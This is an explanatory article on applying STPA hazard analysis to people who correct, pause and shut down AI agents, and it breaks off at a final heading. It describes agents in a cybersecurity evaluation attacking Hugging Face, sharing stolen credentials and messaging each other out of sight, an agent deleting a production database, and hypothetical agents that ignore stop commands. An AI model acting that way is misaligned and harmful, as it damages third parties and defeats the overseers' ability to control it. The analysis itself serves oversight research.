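# Unsafe control actions of human overseers in correcting, pausing and shutting down AI agents

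## Hazard analysis when the controller is a human

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which the lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety Introduction* describes as "investigating an accident before it occurs". Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method's steps in a handbook for practising engineers. They and others have applied it to aircraft, cars, nuclear plants, railways and hospitals.

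STPA covers the people in a system in the same way as software and machinery, which makes it useful for AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system. Its overseer is the person or team with the authority or technical means to correct it, pause it or shut it down. When a safety plan relies on a human who can stop the agent, an analyst using STPA examines how the attempt to stop it could go wrong.

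### Accidents without a broken part

Older methods of hazard analysis, such as fault tree analysis, split a system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail and combine the probabilities. Leveson and Thomas object that this works only where failures are random and components act independently, and that software and people do not behave that way. They cite accidents in which every part met its specification, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose software had to cut the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals. Engineers knew about this effect but had not written it into the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines too early, 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft crashed.

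Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sets out her theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. In STAMP, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact badly.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, as well as others, at lower cost. In a 2024 evaluation, specialists from American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities identified limitations as well as benefits. That evaluation was not fully independent either, since Thomas wrote it with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

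### The control loop

The basic unit of the analysis is a loop in which a controller gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. For the overseer of an AI agent, the controlled process is the agent together with whatever it acts on. Ending the agent's run is one control action. Feedback is any information about the process that reaches the overseer, including logs, alerts, the agent's own progress reports and customer complaints.

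The method separates a controller's process model, which is what it believes about the state and behaviour of the process, from its control algorithm, which is how it gets from those beliefs to a command. In a person, the control algorithm consists of procedures, training and decision-making habits. The accident of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 shows why the distinction matters. The plane touched down softly in a crosswind, the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers, which turn engine power into braking force, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and, with little runway left, applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and eventually hit a highway embankment. The pilots' rule was sound, but their belief about the reversers was false, so more practice at applying the rule would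 not have helped.

Real systems contain many such loops, which analysts arrange in a diagram called the control structure, with higher authority nearer the top. The controller in any loop may be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) note in *From Silos to Systems*, which adapts the method to AI systems. A downward arrow means only that somebody has built, or will build, a way to send the command. "A control structure does not assume obedience," Leveson and Thomas write. They add that disobedience is sometimes right, as when pilots depart from an air traffic instruction to keep the flight safe. An arrow marked "shut down" between an operator and an agent therefore shows that the design includes a way to send that command, and analysts consider later whether the agent stops.

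### The four steps

Suppose that a company runs an agent that reconciles customer accounts and can pay refunds, and that one operator watches over it.

The first step is to name the losses and the hazards. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders refuse to accept, which here might be losing the company's money, the accuracy of its records or the service itself. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, it is a hazard if the agent pays refunds to customers who have no claim to one. The agent merely running is not a hazard, because it has to run to be useful, just as an aircraft has to fly.

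The list of hazards should also include "customer accounts stand half-updated", because every unsafe command must trace back to a hazard on the list. An analyst who lists only the harm a running agent can do will miss the harm that stopping it can do. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) includes "plant is shut down" among the hazards of a nuclear power station, because a station that is off generates no power.

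The second step is to draw the control structure. Leveson and Thomas start with each controller's responsibilities, then identify the commands the controller needs, the beliefs needed to choose among them, and the feedback that would support those beliefs. An operator responsible for ending the run when refunds go wrong needs a command that ends it and feedback that shows the problem, such as a live list that matches each refund to an order. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a flaw, such as a person who can issue a command but gets no feedback about when to use it.

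In the third step, the analyst examines each command for circumstances in which it would be an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard. In the fourth step, the analyst explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a correct command could have no effect; these explanations are called loss scenarios.

### Correcting, pausing, shutting down and resuming

People use the word "stop" for several commands that an analyst has to keep apart. A correction changes the agent's instructions, permissions, outputs or training without ending its operation. For example, the operator might remove the agent's right to pay refunds above a certain sum. A pause halts the agent until someone gives the command to resume, and a paused agent may keep its passwords and its place in the task. A shutdown ends the agent's operation, including the processes and access rights through which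 it could go on acting. If an operator closes the agent's window while a payment job that the agent scheduled is still waiting to run at midnight, the operator has not shut the agent down.

The analysis needs to treat "resume" as a separate command from "pause". Leveson and Thomas separate "power off" and "power on" in this way in their aircraft example, so leaving equipment off for too long counts as giving the "power on" command too late or not at all. Similarly, ending a pause too early counts as giving the "resume" command too soon. The diagram needs to include anyone who can resume the agent, even if someone else paused it.

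Corrections raise a further difficulty because they have content. The analyst must also ask whether a correction could be too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction, as with any command that specifies an amount or a direction.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In one of the handbook's worked examples, a flight crew can switch off the computer that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, much as a human overseer can shut down an AI agent. The crew could cause a hazard by leaving the computer on when the brakes behave abnormally, by switching it off when it is working normally and they need its anti-skid function, or by switching it off before automatic braking has finished. These cases follow a general scheme with four entries, which apply to the refund agent as follows.

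| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The overseer does not give it | The operator lets the run continue while the agent is paying wrong refunds. |
| The overseer gives it in a situation where it does harm | The operator ends the run while the agent is halfway through moving balances between accounts. |
| The overseer gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator ends the run an hour after the first wrong refund. |
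| The overseer holds it too long or lets go too soon | The operator blocks the agent's network access for ten minutes, while wrong refunds stay in its queue for an hour. |

The last row applies only to commands with a duration, such as a block that works as long as someone keeps it in place.

A full entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, because shutting down an agent is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. It has to describe the actual situation, not what the operator believes. "The operator does not end the run because the agent seems fine" mixes the unsafe action with its cause, and the cause belongs in the fourth step.

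Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". The categories do cover every form an error can take, but the analyst still has to supply the contexts, and one who never thinks of a half-finished transfer will leave the second row empty. STPA is also a worst-case analysis. A backup stop button does not remove an entry from the list, because the backup may fail too. The entries have no probabilities, so analysts can rank them by the losses they lead to, but cannot use STPA to work out which error the operator is most likely to make.

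### Where the loop gives way

For the fourth step, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) sorts loss scenarios into four classes by where in the loop things go wrong. A missed shutdown of the refund agent can illustrate all four.

The operator may have correct feedback and still decide badly, for example by reading a log that shows the wrong refunds and letting the run continue. In Thomas's method, the analyst asks why someone would make that decision and looks for the answer in the person's responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, reading of the signals, current state and other incoming information. In the handbook's example, a fault light comes on and the crew leave the brake computer running because switching it off was not in their procedures. The same could happen at a company whose written procedure reserves shutdown for outages and doesn't mention wrong payments.

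The feedback may also be wrong, late or missing. The refund log may update only overnight, or the agent may report in its summary that all accounts balance when they do not. Thomas gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example and stresses that no sensor had to fail, because the touchdown sensor responded to strong enough vibration as its specification required. He also lists too much information, and information in a form the controller cannot use, among the causes.

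The operator may also give a command that the system fails to carry out. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft battery incident in which a control system should have opened valves to clear smoke. The malfunction that produced the smoke also cut power to that system, so the valves could not move. Similarly, an agent that floods a server with requests could block a stop command that has to pass through that server.

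Finally, the process may not respond to a command it receives. On a wet runway, an aircraft can keep sliding after its brakes engage. An agent might treat an instruction to stop as one more message and finish its task first. Research on corrigibility concerns this part of the loop. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown and does not resist, evade or manipulate them.

Unwanted stops fit the same scheme. Another program may send the shutdown signal when the operator has not, or the agent may halt with no command at all. Combining the four classes with the four types of unsafe control action gives sixteen scenario types to check. Thomas reports that in eight years of use this approach has always revealed scenarios that earlier analyses missed, though it has more rules and requires longer training. He is judging his own technique, but he draws on a long list of projects, including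 work at Google and the US Army.

### Human error as a starting point

Only one of Thomas's four classes covers bad decisions by someone who had the facts, but all four can be recorded in an incident report as "the operator failed to stop the agent".

Accident investigators have a long record of stopping at human error. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railroad workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents*. Managers blamed worker error. Workers continued to couple trains by hand until the law forbade it. In 1947 the psychologist Paul Fitts reviewed 460 cases of "pilot error" and found that in many of them pilots had confused the handles for the flaps and the landing gear. *The New View of Human Error*, a chapter in Sidney Dekker's field guide to the subject,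 describes Fitts's study as the beginning of a shift toward treating error as the starting point of an investigation.

The old habit comes partly from how people describe accidents. Leveson's 2011 slides list the events before a ferry capsized: a deckhand did not close the doors, the captain was in a hurry to leave, and the bosun did not check. A chain like that nearly always includes a person whose act or omission can be treated as the cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls this "root cause seduction". Finding a single culprit gives an illusion of control, and the organisation then has the same accident again.

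In one case from the handbook, pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the rudder pedals in a flight simulator, though the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a halt, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip. Without that signal, pilots braked harder and for longer. The best remedy was to change the software rather than blame the pilots, retrain them or buy stronger pedals.

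Dismissing a careless operator leaves the screen, the procedure and the workload unchanged for the next person, and these are the things a designer can change. STPA does not settle who deserves blame, so it does not excuse carelessness, and an employer may still have good grounds to discipline someone.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies Leveson's theory to accidents that have already happened. In 2024, Polly Harrington, Thomas and colleagues used it on an incident in medical laboratory testing to find out why actions that proved unsafe had seemed reasonable at the time. After an AI agent has done damage, investigators using CAST would examine the control loop rather than ask why the operator did not press stop. They would ask what the operator's screen showed at each moment, how old that information was, what the operator believed the agent was doing, and whether the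 written procedure covered the case. They would also ask what consequences a person would have faced for ordering a needless shutdown. Finally, they would need to test the stop mechanism to learn whether a timely command would have worked, because an operator who never pressed the button cannot know.

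## Mapping who can stop the agent and how each action can be unsafe

Suppose a software company uses an AI coding agent to maintain its production systems, the servers and databases its customers rely on. The agent takes requests from a queue, writes code, runs commands and deploys its changes. Several copies of the agent, called instances, often work at once. An on-call engineer monitors them while also handling every other alarm during the shift, and a safety team can suspend the agent across the whole company. The company trains the model behind the agent on records of the agent's earlier work.

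An analyst using STPA would want to know exactly who at this invented company can stop the agent, and what keeps running after each of their commands.

### Who commands whom

The analyst can start the control structure at the bottom, with the production systems. The coding agent is one level up. It changes code, settings and data, and gets test results and error messages back, so it is a controller and is itself controlled by people.

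The on-call engineer is above the agent. The engineer sends it messages, sets its permissions and can end an instance. They learn about the agent from its replies, its logs, alarms on the production systems and complaints from customers.

The safety team writes the rules for when the engineer must step in. It also has commands that bypass the engineer, and it relies on a monitoring program that searches the agent's logs for suspicious activity. Executives decide how widely the company uses the agent and what the safety team may do without asking them. At the top, a regulator issues rules to the company and receives reports of serious incidents.

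Commands may skip a level, as in Leveson and Thomas's example of pilots who normally brake through a computer but can work the brakes by hand in an emergency. They also describe a trade-off. If the engineer and the safety team can each end an instance, neither has to wait for the other, but each may assume the other is already doing it. If the safety team can only tell the engineer to end the instance, responsibility is clear, but the stop takes longer and depends on the engineer answering the phone.

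Commands and feedback are easy to confuse when drawing the arrows. An alert from the monitoring program is feedback, because the program has no authority over the safety team, even though the team responds to it. The agent's requests for wider access are also feedback, even if the engineer grants every one within seconds. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control has to respond, but the pilot does not control it. They add that such mistakes usually do little harm. An analyst who has drawn a command as feedback will find the same problem later, when examining what happens if that feedback is late or missing.

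### Seven commands instead of one

This company's overseers have seven commands, and each leaves something different running, so a single arrow marked "stop the agent" would hide important differences between them.

| Command | Who can give it | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | Engineer | The instance, possibly still on its old task |
| Change permissions | Engineer | The instance, with the access it has left |
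| End one instance | Engineer or safety team | Other instances, and jobs that the ended instance scheduled |
| Revoke credentials | Safety team | The instance, without valid passwords or keys |
| Suspend the deployment | Safety team | Scheduled jobs, with all credentials still valid |
| Pause training | Safety team, through the training team | The agent, on its current model |
| Resume | Safety team or an executive | Whatever the pause had halted |

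Messages and permission changes are corrections. Changing permissions alters what the agent's account may do, while revoking credentials cancels the passwords and keys, including any the agent has copied elsewhere. Suspending the deployment halts every instance and prevents new ones from starting until someone resumes it.

To shut the agent down completely, the overseers would have to end its instances, cancel the jobs it scheduled and revoke its credentials. No single command in the table does all three, and the engineer in this company cannot revoke the credentials.

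Pausing training needs its own row because the agent's daily work and its training run separately. If the safety team suspends the deployment after problems overnight, the training team may still be training the next version of the model on that night's records. Two parties may have the authority to resume the agent, so an executive could restart it after the safety team had suspended it.

### The authority that nobody holds on paper

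Outsiders cannot see such a diagram for a real AI laboratory, but they can try to reconstruct one from what laboratories publish. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) does this for a generic frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable AI models and uses them internally to write code. Its sources include the safety frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, the companies' risk reports, and Californian and European law.

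They used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a method related to STPA for finding gaps in a written description of how people intend to run a system. They first combined their sources into one description. For each command in it, they recorded who gives the command, what it acts on and what feedback guides its use. They wrote "absent" where the sources lacked this information, rather than guess. The resulting model had 15 controllers and 21 rows of commands.

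The lower levels were documented well enough for Carlucci and colleagues to identify who or what reviews the agent's code, approves its unusual commands and checks its logs. At higher levels, they found four commands whose holder was not named. One was to pause or restrict the use of a model, or to reroute its work to a weaker, trusted model or to people. The others were to update the policy on what the model may access, to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report incidents to the regulator.

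The entry for pausing also lacks any feedback to guide the decision. A laboratory is supposed to pause, restrict or reroute if confidence in the main system drops far enough, but the entry names no holder, so nobody outside the laboratory can tell whose confidence counts. The combined description lists options for staff who respond to incidents, such as reversing the damage, patching the safeguards and changing the training, but it does not list halting the agent.

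Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive-level safety officer may expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but found no counterpart with the authority to reduce deployment. Their own list of commands complicates this claim, because it gives the safety officer the power to restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. A narrower and more secure claim is that the public documents name nobody who may withdraw an early authorisation or pull back a model already in use.

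These findings cover public documents, not what happens inside any laboratory. A company may have given someone the authority to pause its agents without publishing it, and Carlucci and colleagues say that the missing roles may exist. The gap still matters to regulators and auditors, who cannot check whether a person has the information and means to order a pause if they do not know who that person is. An analyst inside a company could settle the question by asking who would order a pause in the middle of the night.

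### Unsafe control actions for the coding agent

To build the table of unsafe control actions for the invented company, the analyst needs hazards that cover both an agent that goes on too long and an agent that people interrupt. Five are enough for a first pass:

- H1: The agent is damaging production systems or customer data.
- H2: A production system is in a half-changed state.
- H3: A service or repair that customers depend on has stopped.
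- H4: The agent, or a job it started, has access that its task does not need.
- H5: The agent's model has learned from records of harmful work.

"Resume" is a separate command here, and restoring a permission counts as another permission change, so none of the seven commands has a duration. The table therefore needs no duration column.

| Command | Not given | Given where it does harm | Given too early or too late |
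|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | The engineer sends no correction while the agent is changing the wrong database (H1). | The engineer tells the agent to delete old records that have no backup (H1). | The engineer corrects the agent after it has put a faulty change into service (H1). |
| Change permissions | The engineer leaves the agent's access to customer data in place after the task that needed it (H4). | The engineer removes database access while the agent is halfway through moving records (H2). | The engineer restores access before anyone has repaired the fault (H1). |
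| End one instance | The engineer lets an instance run while it is deleting customer records (H1). | The engineer ends an instance while it is halfway through moving records (H2). | The engineer ends the instance ten minutes after the first deletion (H1). |
| Revoke credentials | The safety team leaves a key valid while a job from an ended instance is still using it (H4). | The safety team revokes a key that the billing service also uses (H3). | The safety team revokes a key after the agent has used it to create new ones (H4). |
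| Suspend the deployment | The safety team lets all instances run while several are making the same harmful change (H1). | The safety team suspends the agent while it is restoring a failed service (H3). | The safety team suspends the agent after a harmful change has reached every server (H1). |
| Pause training | The safety team lets training continue while it is using records of a harmful run (H5). | The safety team pauses training that would remove a dangerous fault from the model in use (H1). | The safety team pauses training after the model has learned from the harmful run (H5). |
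| Resume | The safety team keeps the agent suspended after the repair, while urgent maintenance piles up (H3). | An executive resumes training while records of the harmful run are still in the training data (H5). | The safety team resumes the deployment before anyone has repaired the fault that led to the suspension (H1). |

Whether a stop comes too late depends on how much damage the agent can do within the stop latency, the time from its first harmful action to the moment it can no longer act. Both "too early" entries concern lifting a restriction. An analyst at a real company would add others, such as an engineer ending a slow instance just before it finishes a repair.

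Some entries in the table conflict because both acting and not acting create a hazard. For example, an instance moving customer records to a new database might delete some of them through a mistake in its code. If the engineer does nothing, the deletions continue, but ending the instance leaves the records split between two databases. STPA does not show which hazard to accept, but a designer who sees both in the table may think of giving the engineer a command that avoids them, such as a permission setting that removes the agent's right to delete but leaves its right to copy.

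The entry on revoking a key too late shows why the order of commands can matter as well as their speed. An agent can use a powerful key to open further accounts, and cancelling the key does not close them. Carlucci and colleagues' safety constraints, the conditions that the system has to meet, therefore say that after an agent has misused excess permissions, the company must also revoke any credentials derived from them and remove the accounts the agent created.

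### How published tables treat the stop command

Carlucci and colleagues used a smaller model for their STPA than the one with fifteen controllers. The smaller model has a software engineer, a safety and security oversight team, and the coding agent, with the company's codebase at the bottom. The engineer can send chat commands, change permissions and "kill" an instance of the agent. The oversight team can also kill an instance or replace the agent's output with a response from a trusted model.

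Much of their table matches the one above. For example, the engineer may leave excess permissions in place, or the oversight team may kill an instance only after it has produced harmful output. An important difference is in the engineer's row for killing an instance, which lists a stop as needed only when the agent has stopped answering or keeps refusing commands. This leaves out an agent that replies helpfully while deleting records. Carlucci and colleagues cover harmful output in the oversight team's row, but at the invented company the on-call engineer may see the damage first, so the engineer's row needs the same entry.

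Their context for a harmful stop is that the model "is operating normally". This includes stops that may do no harm, such as ending a working instance between tasks, and leaves out harmful ones, such as stopping a malfunctioning instance halfway through moving records. Their later loss scenarios are more specific. In one, a stop comes between the destructive and constructive halves of an operation, and in another, a terminated process leaves shared resources locked.

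The hazards they attach to needless stops are also hard to follow. They link killing a normally working instance to two hazards: safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities, and a task beyond what the company has validated the model to do. Killing such an instance causes neither. None of their eight hazards covers a stopped service or a half-finished change. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider adding a hazard when they find an important unsafe control action that matches no existing one, and that advice applies here.

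The duration column is empty throughout their table, including both rows for killing an instance. Those two cells are correctly empty, because killing an instance happens at a single moment. But the table omits the commands for suspending and resuming a deployment, so it doesn't cover restarting the agent too soon, even though one of their safety constraints forbids the company to resume operation after certain losses until someone has validated the safeguards.

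The table for the coding agent lists "resume" as a separate command. An analyst who does not list it separately can still catch the mistake by treating the pause as a state that the overseer maintains and may end too soon. Analysts miss the mistake only if they treat stopping as a momentary act and also leave out "resume".

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, treats a stop as having a duration. In his example, a company uses an AI agent for research and worries that it will send secret code to outsiders. One row of his table lists four mistakes that the team able to shut down the deployment might make: failing to do so when a leak occurs, doing so when there was no leak, delaying, and keeping the deployment down too long after dealing with the problem. By including the last mistake, Mylius counts lost time as a drawback of stopping, but he does not list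 the opposite mistake of ending the shutdown too soon.

The row also assumes that the team can give the command. Mylius lists one possible reason a shutdown might come late: security staff lack the authority to enforce it against research managers who want to keep the agent running. An analyst who had checked the control structure first would have found an arrow from the security staff to the deployment representing authority the staff did not have.

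### A human controller over an AI system

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) does include premature resumption. It covers a human controller who supervises a system containing AI, and includes a table of causes that a safety analyst can use as prompts. In the worked example, an intelligence agency uses an agent to read chat messages and flag bomb threats. Human overseers check samples of its work and can modify the agent or take it out of operation.

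Their list of unsafe control actions includes an overseer who leaves an inadequate agent in operation and one who removes it too late. Under wrong duration, they list an overseer who takes the agent out of operation, believes it is safe and reinstates it. This entry covers a mistake that the other two analyses omit, but its wording mixes the command with its cause. It would be stricter to write that the overseer reinstates the agent while it still fails to flag bomb threats, and to leave the mistaken belief to the loss scenarios.

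Barrett and colleagues also combine "continued AI operation" and "kill switch" into a single control action. This is useful because it treats keeping the agent running as a decision the overseer can get wrong. Their example of a cause is an agent with goals of its own that complies only with commands that suit those goals. They classify this as an unsafe action by the human, whose beliefs about the agent were wrong. That makes sense if the overseer trusted the agent to obey and so never used a stronger command. But if the overseer gave the right command in time and the agent ignored it, Thomas's scheme places the failure in the controlled process, and better judgement by the overseer would not have prevented it.

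Barrett and colleagues limit their scope to one simple control loop while the system is in operation. They leave out the managers and regulators above the controller, except as a source of safety rules. They also leave out interactions among several agents, human controllers who rely on AI for help, and people who deliberately subvert the system. At the invented company, their table would help with the loop between the engineer and a single instance, but it would give little guidance on an executive who overrules the safety team or a safety team that sees the agent only through an AI monitor.

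### Limits of the method

Two competent analysts could draw the invented company differently. One might make the training team a separate controller, and another might treat it as part of the path that carries the safety team's command. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements open to inspection without removing them. Mylius accepts that critics may find STPA subjective, but argues that expert judgement may be the best available approach where data are sparse. Thomas designed his newer procedure for loss scenarios partly to make the results depend less on the analyst and to help reviewers find gaps.

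Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they then verified. They used a separate instance of the model to group the scenarios into 35 general types. They warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

The tables also do not show which mistakes are likely. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because estimating likelihood and severity would require records of incidents and of how often people intervene, which laboratories do not publish. They have not confirmed that any of their scenarios occurs in practice. Mylius worked from a scenario in an earlier paper, and Barrett and colleagues from a hypothetical agency, so none of the three analyses tests a table against a company's actual operations. The analyses are also not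 fully independent, because Fillingham co-wrote two of the papers and both of those teams thank Mylius for his advice.

Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every hazard. The table for the coding agent, for example, omits the case of an engineer who shuts down an instance that the safety team is keeping running to trace an intruder. The company couldn't prepare for that case until someone thought of it.

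## Shutdown that comes too late or never

In the table for the invented software company, the engineer shuts down an instance ten minutes after it first deletes customer records. The harm caused by this delay depends on how fast the agent works and how soon the damage becomes permanent. An analyst can estimate both, and can break the delay into parts to see which are worth shortening.

### Four delays in a row

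Stop latency, counted from the agent's first harmful action, is the sum of four delays:

stop latency = detection time + attention time + decision time + execution time

Detection ends when an alert or other signal of the harm appears. Attention ends when someone who can respond has read it. Decision covers investigation and approval, and ends with the order to stop. Execution ends when the order has taken effect everywhere the agent can act.

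A stop is in time only if this sum is shorter than the time from the first harmful action to an irreversible loss. Carlucci and colleagues include a similar deadline when they define loss of control inside an AI company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a company can lose control of an agent whose stop command works perfectly if nobody can give the command soon enough.

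The delays add up because each step normally waits for the one before. Some steps can overlap, for example if the safety team prepares to revoke the agent's keys while an executive considers the request. Since STPA is a worst-case analysis, the figures should be worst-case delays rather than averages.

### Sixty minutes and 180 actions

Suppose the company's coding agent begins making harmful changes to the production systems and takes one consequential action every 20 seconds.

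| Delay | What ends it | Minutes | Agent's actions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitoring program raises an alert | 30 | 90 |
| Attention | Someone on the safety team reads it | 10 | 30 |
| Decision | An executive approves the stop | 15 | 45 |
| Execution | The safety team revokes the agent's access | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 60 | 180 |

Checking each action before it takes effect removes the 30-minute detection delay and prevents 90 actions. That is four times as many as halving the approval time, which saves seven and a half minutes, or about 22 actions. Approval time is still an obvious target because people notice themselves waiting for it.

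The saving could be larger if the check holds a suspicious action until someone answers. The 30 minutes people take to read, approve and revoke then cause a delay instead of damage, at least for the kinds of harm the check recognises. If the check only raises an alert and lets the action proceed, the agent still takes 90 actions in that time.

A person who spent 20 seconds checking each action would have time for nothing else and could cover only one instance. The company would have to leave most checks to software or ask for human approval only before irreversible actions.

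The assumed pace is realistic. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over roughly four and a half days, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This is an average of about one action every 22 seconds. The average combines the work of many agents and includes quiet periods, so the busiest stretches were faster.

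The 30-minute delay matches the monitoring latency in Carlucci and colleagues' published combined description of a frontier laboratory. They question whether that is short enough, given how fast agents act. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring of internal agents as offline, with reviews after a session ends. Problems are then detected only after the session is over, and the company may have already adopted the agent's code before the review is finished.

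The causes of a late "kill" command that Carlucci and colleagues list include a signal that reaches the controller late and an overseer who sees the need to act but has to wait for the organisation's decision procedure. The late signal adds time to detection or attention. The wait adds time to the decision, and a faster monitoring program would not shorten it.

### When late amounts to never

Some losses grow with every action an agent takes. If the coding agent corrupts one customer's records each time it acts, stopping it after 60 minutes is much worse than stopping it after 30, but still better than letting it continue.

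Other losses happen all at once. Suppose the agent's tenth harmful action, three minutes after its first, deletes the only copy of the customer database. For this loss, stopping the agent after 60, 52 or 30 minutes is equivalent to never stopping it. Halving the approval time would not help, because the total delay must be under three minutes to save the database.

PocketOS is a more extreme case. In 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database in a reported nine seconds. Even if the deletion had taken ten times as long, it would have finished before anyone could revoke access, which takes five minutes and is the fastest step in the table. Noticing, reading and understanding an alert would alone have used up the time, so no one could realistically have stopped the deletion once it had started.

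A control that acts before the deletion could have helped in such a case. The agent's account might lack permission to delete a production database, or the system might wait a day before carrying out a deletion. A backup that the agent cannot reach would not prevent or delay the deletion but would make it reversible.

A shutdown can come too late to prevent one loss but in time to prevent another. An overseer who finds that an agent has deleted a database should still shut the agent down, because the agent may have access to other systems. The analyst therefore has to compare the shutdown latency with a separate deadline for each loss.

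### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI that measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The detailed timeline in a technical report OpenAI later published makes it possible to partly reconstruct what the humans did. Dates and times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|
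| Saturday 27 June | After an alert about unusual network activity, OpenAI's responders trace it to the evaluation. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| Sunday 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| Tuesday 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face's production systems. |
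| Friday 17 July | Having read Hugging Face's public disclosure, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data. |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about suspicious activity inside its own systems. |
| Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation runs. |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |

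*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face itself cut off the agents' access on 13 July, before OpenAI tried to stop them. Most of OpenAI's delay was in detecting the problem. More than eight days passed between the first breach of Hugging Face's production systems and the alert of 19 July, and about five and a half hours between that alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. The alert concerned different activity, and OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face only by investigating it.

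Human overseers could have limited this attack by stopping the agents earlier. The agents first obtained data from a production system at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. If OpenAI had received an alert at 04:38 and responded as quickly as it did on 19 July, its staff would have begun stopping the runs at about 10:12, almost six hours before those commands. Some credentials would already have leaked, since the agents were sharing them with one another within half an hour of the first breach. But most of the damage, including administrator access to several groups of servers, came later.

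The alert of 27 June shows a different weakness. Someone read it, investigated and identified the right evaluation two weeks before the attack. In STPA terms, the overseers had feedback but did not give the command. That decision may have seemed reasonable at the time, because an evaluation of hacking skills should produce activity that looks like hacking.

Ending that one run would probably not have been enough. OpenAI cut the agents off on 5 July, but the attack came from runs that started after it resumed the evaluations. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep the evaluations suspended until it understood what its agents were doing. One of its teams already knew part of this, having seen an agent in late May exchange messages with others through a shared service and use the internet when it was not supposed to. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response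 did not know in early July how significant the messages were. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents' pace. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The report does not separate the time staff took to notice it from the time they took to decide what to do. Over the next five and a half hours, agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys and gained control of more machines. One agent completed its evaluation task at 17:34 (10:34 in San Francisco), and the responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

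Executing the shutdown took even longer. OpenAI blocked new launches of the evaluation by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version. An overseer needs to know how many copies of an agent exist and where they run before a shutdown begins.

Hugging Face was also slow to stop the attack, and most of its delay came after detection. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among the company's improvements that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Since the attack began on a Saturday, this suggests that attention was part of the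 problem.

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether checking each risky command before it ran would have helped. OpenAI already offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews such commands and either blocks them or asks the user, but the evaluation did not use it. When OpenAI applied this mode to records of the incident, the second model flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This supports checking commands before they run, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and already knew that these runs contained an attack.

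Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the most important human decisions, the advice of 27 June and the response of 19 July, and the public depends on OpenAI's own account of them.

### One hour at the UK AI Security Institute

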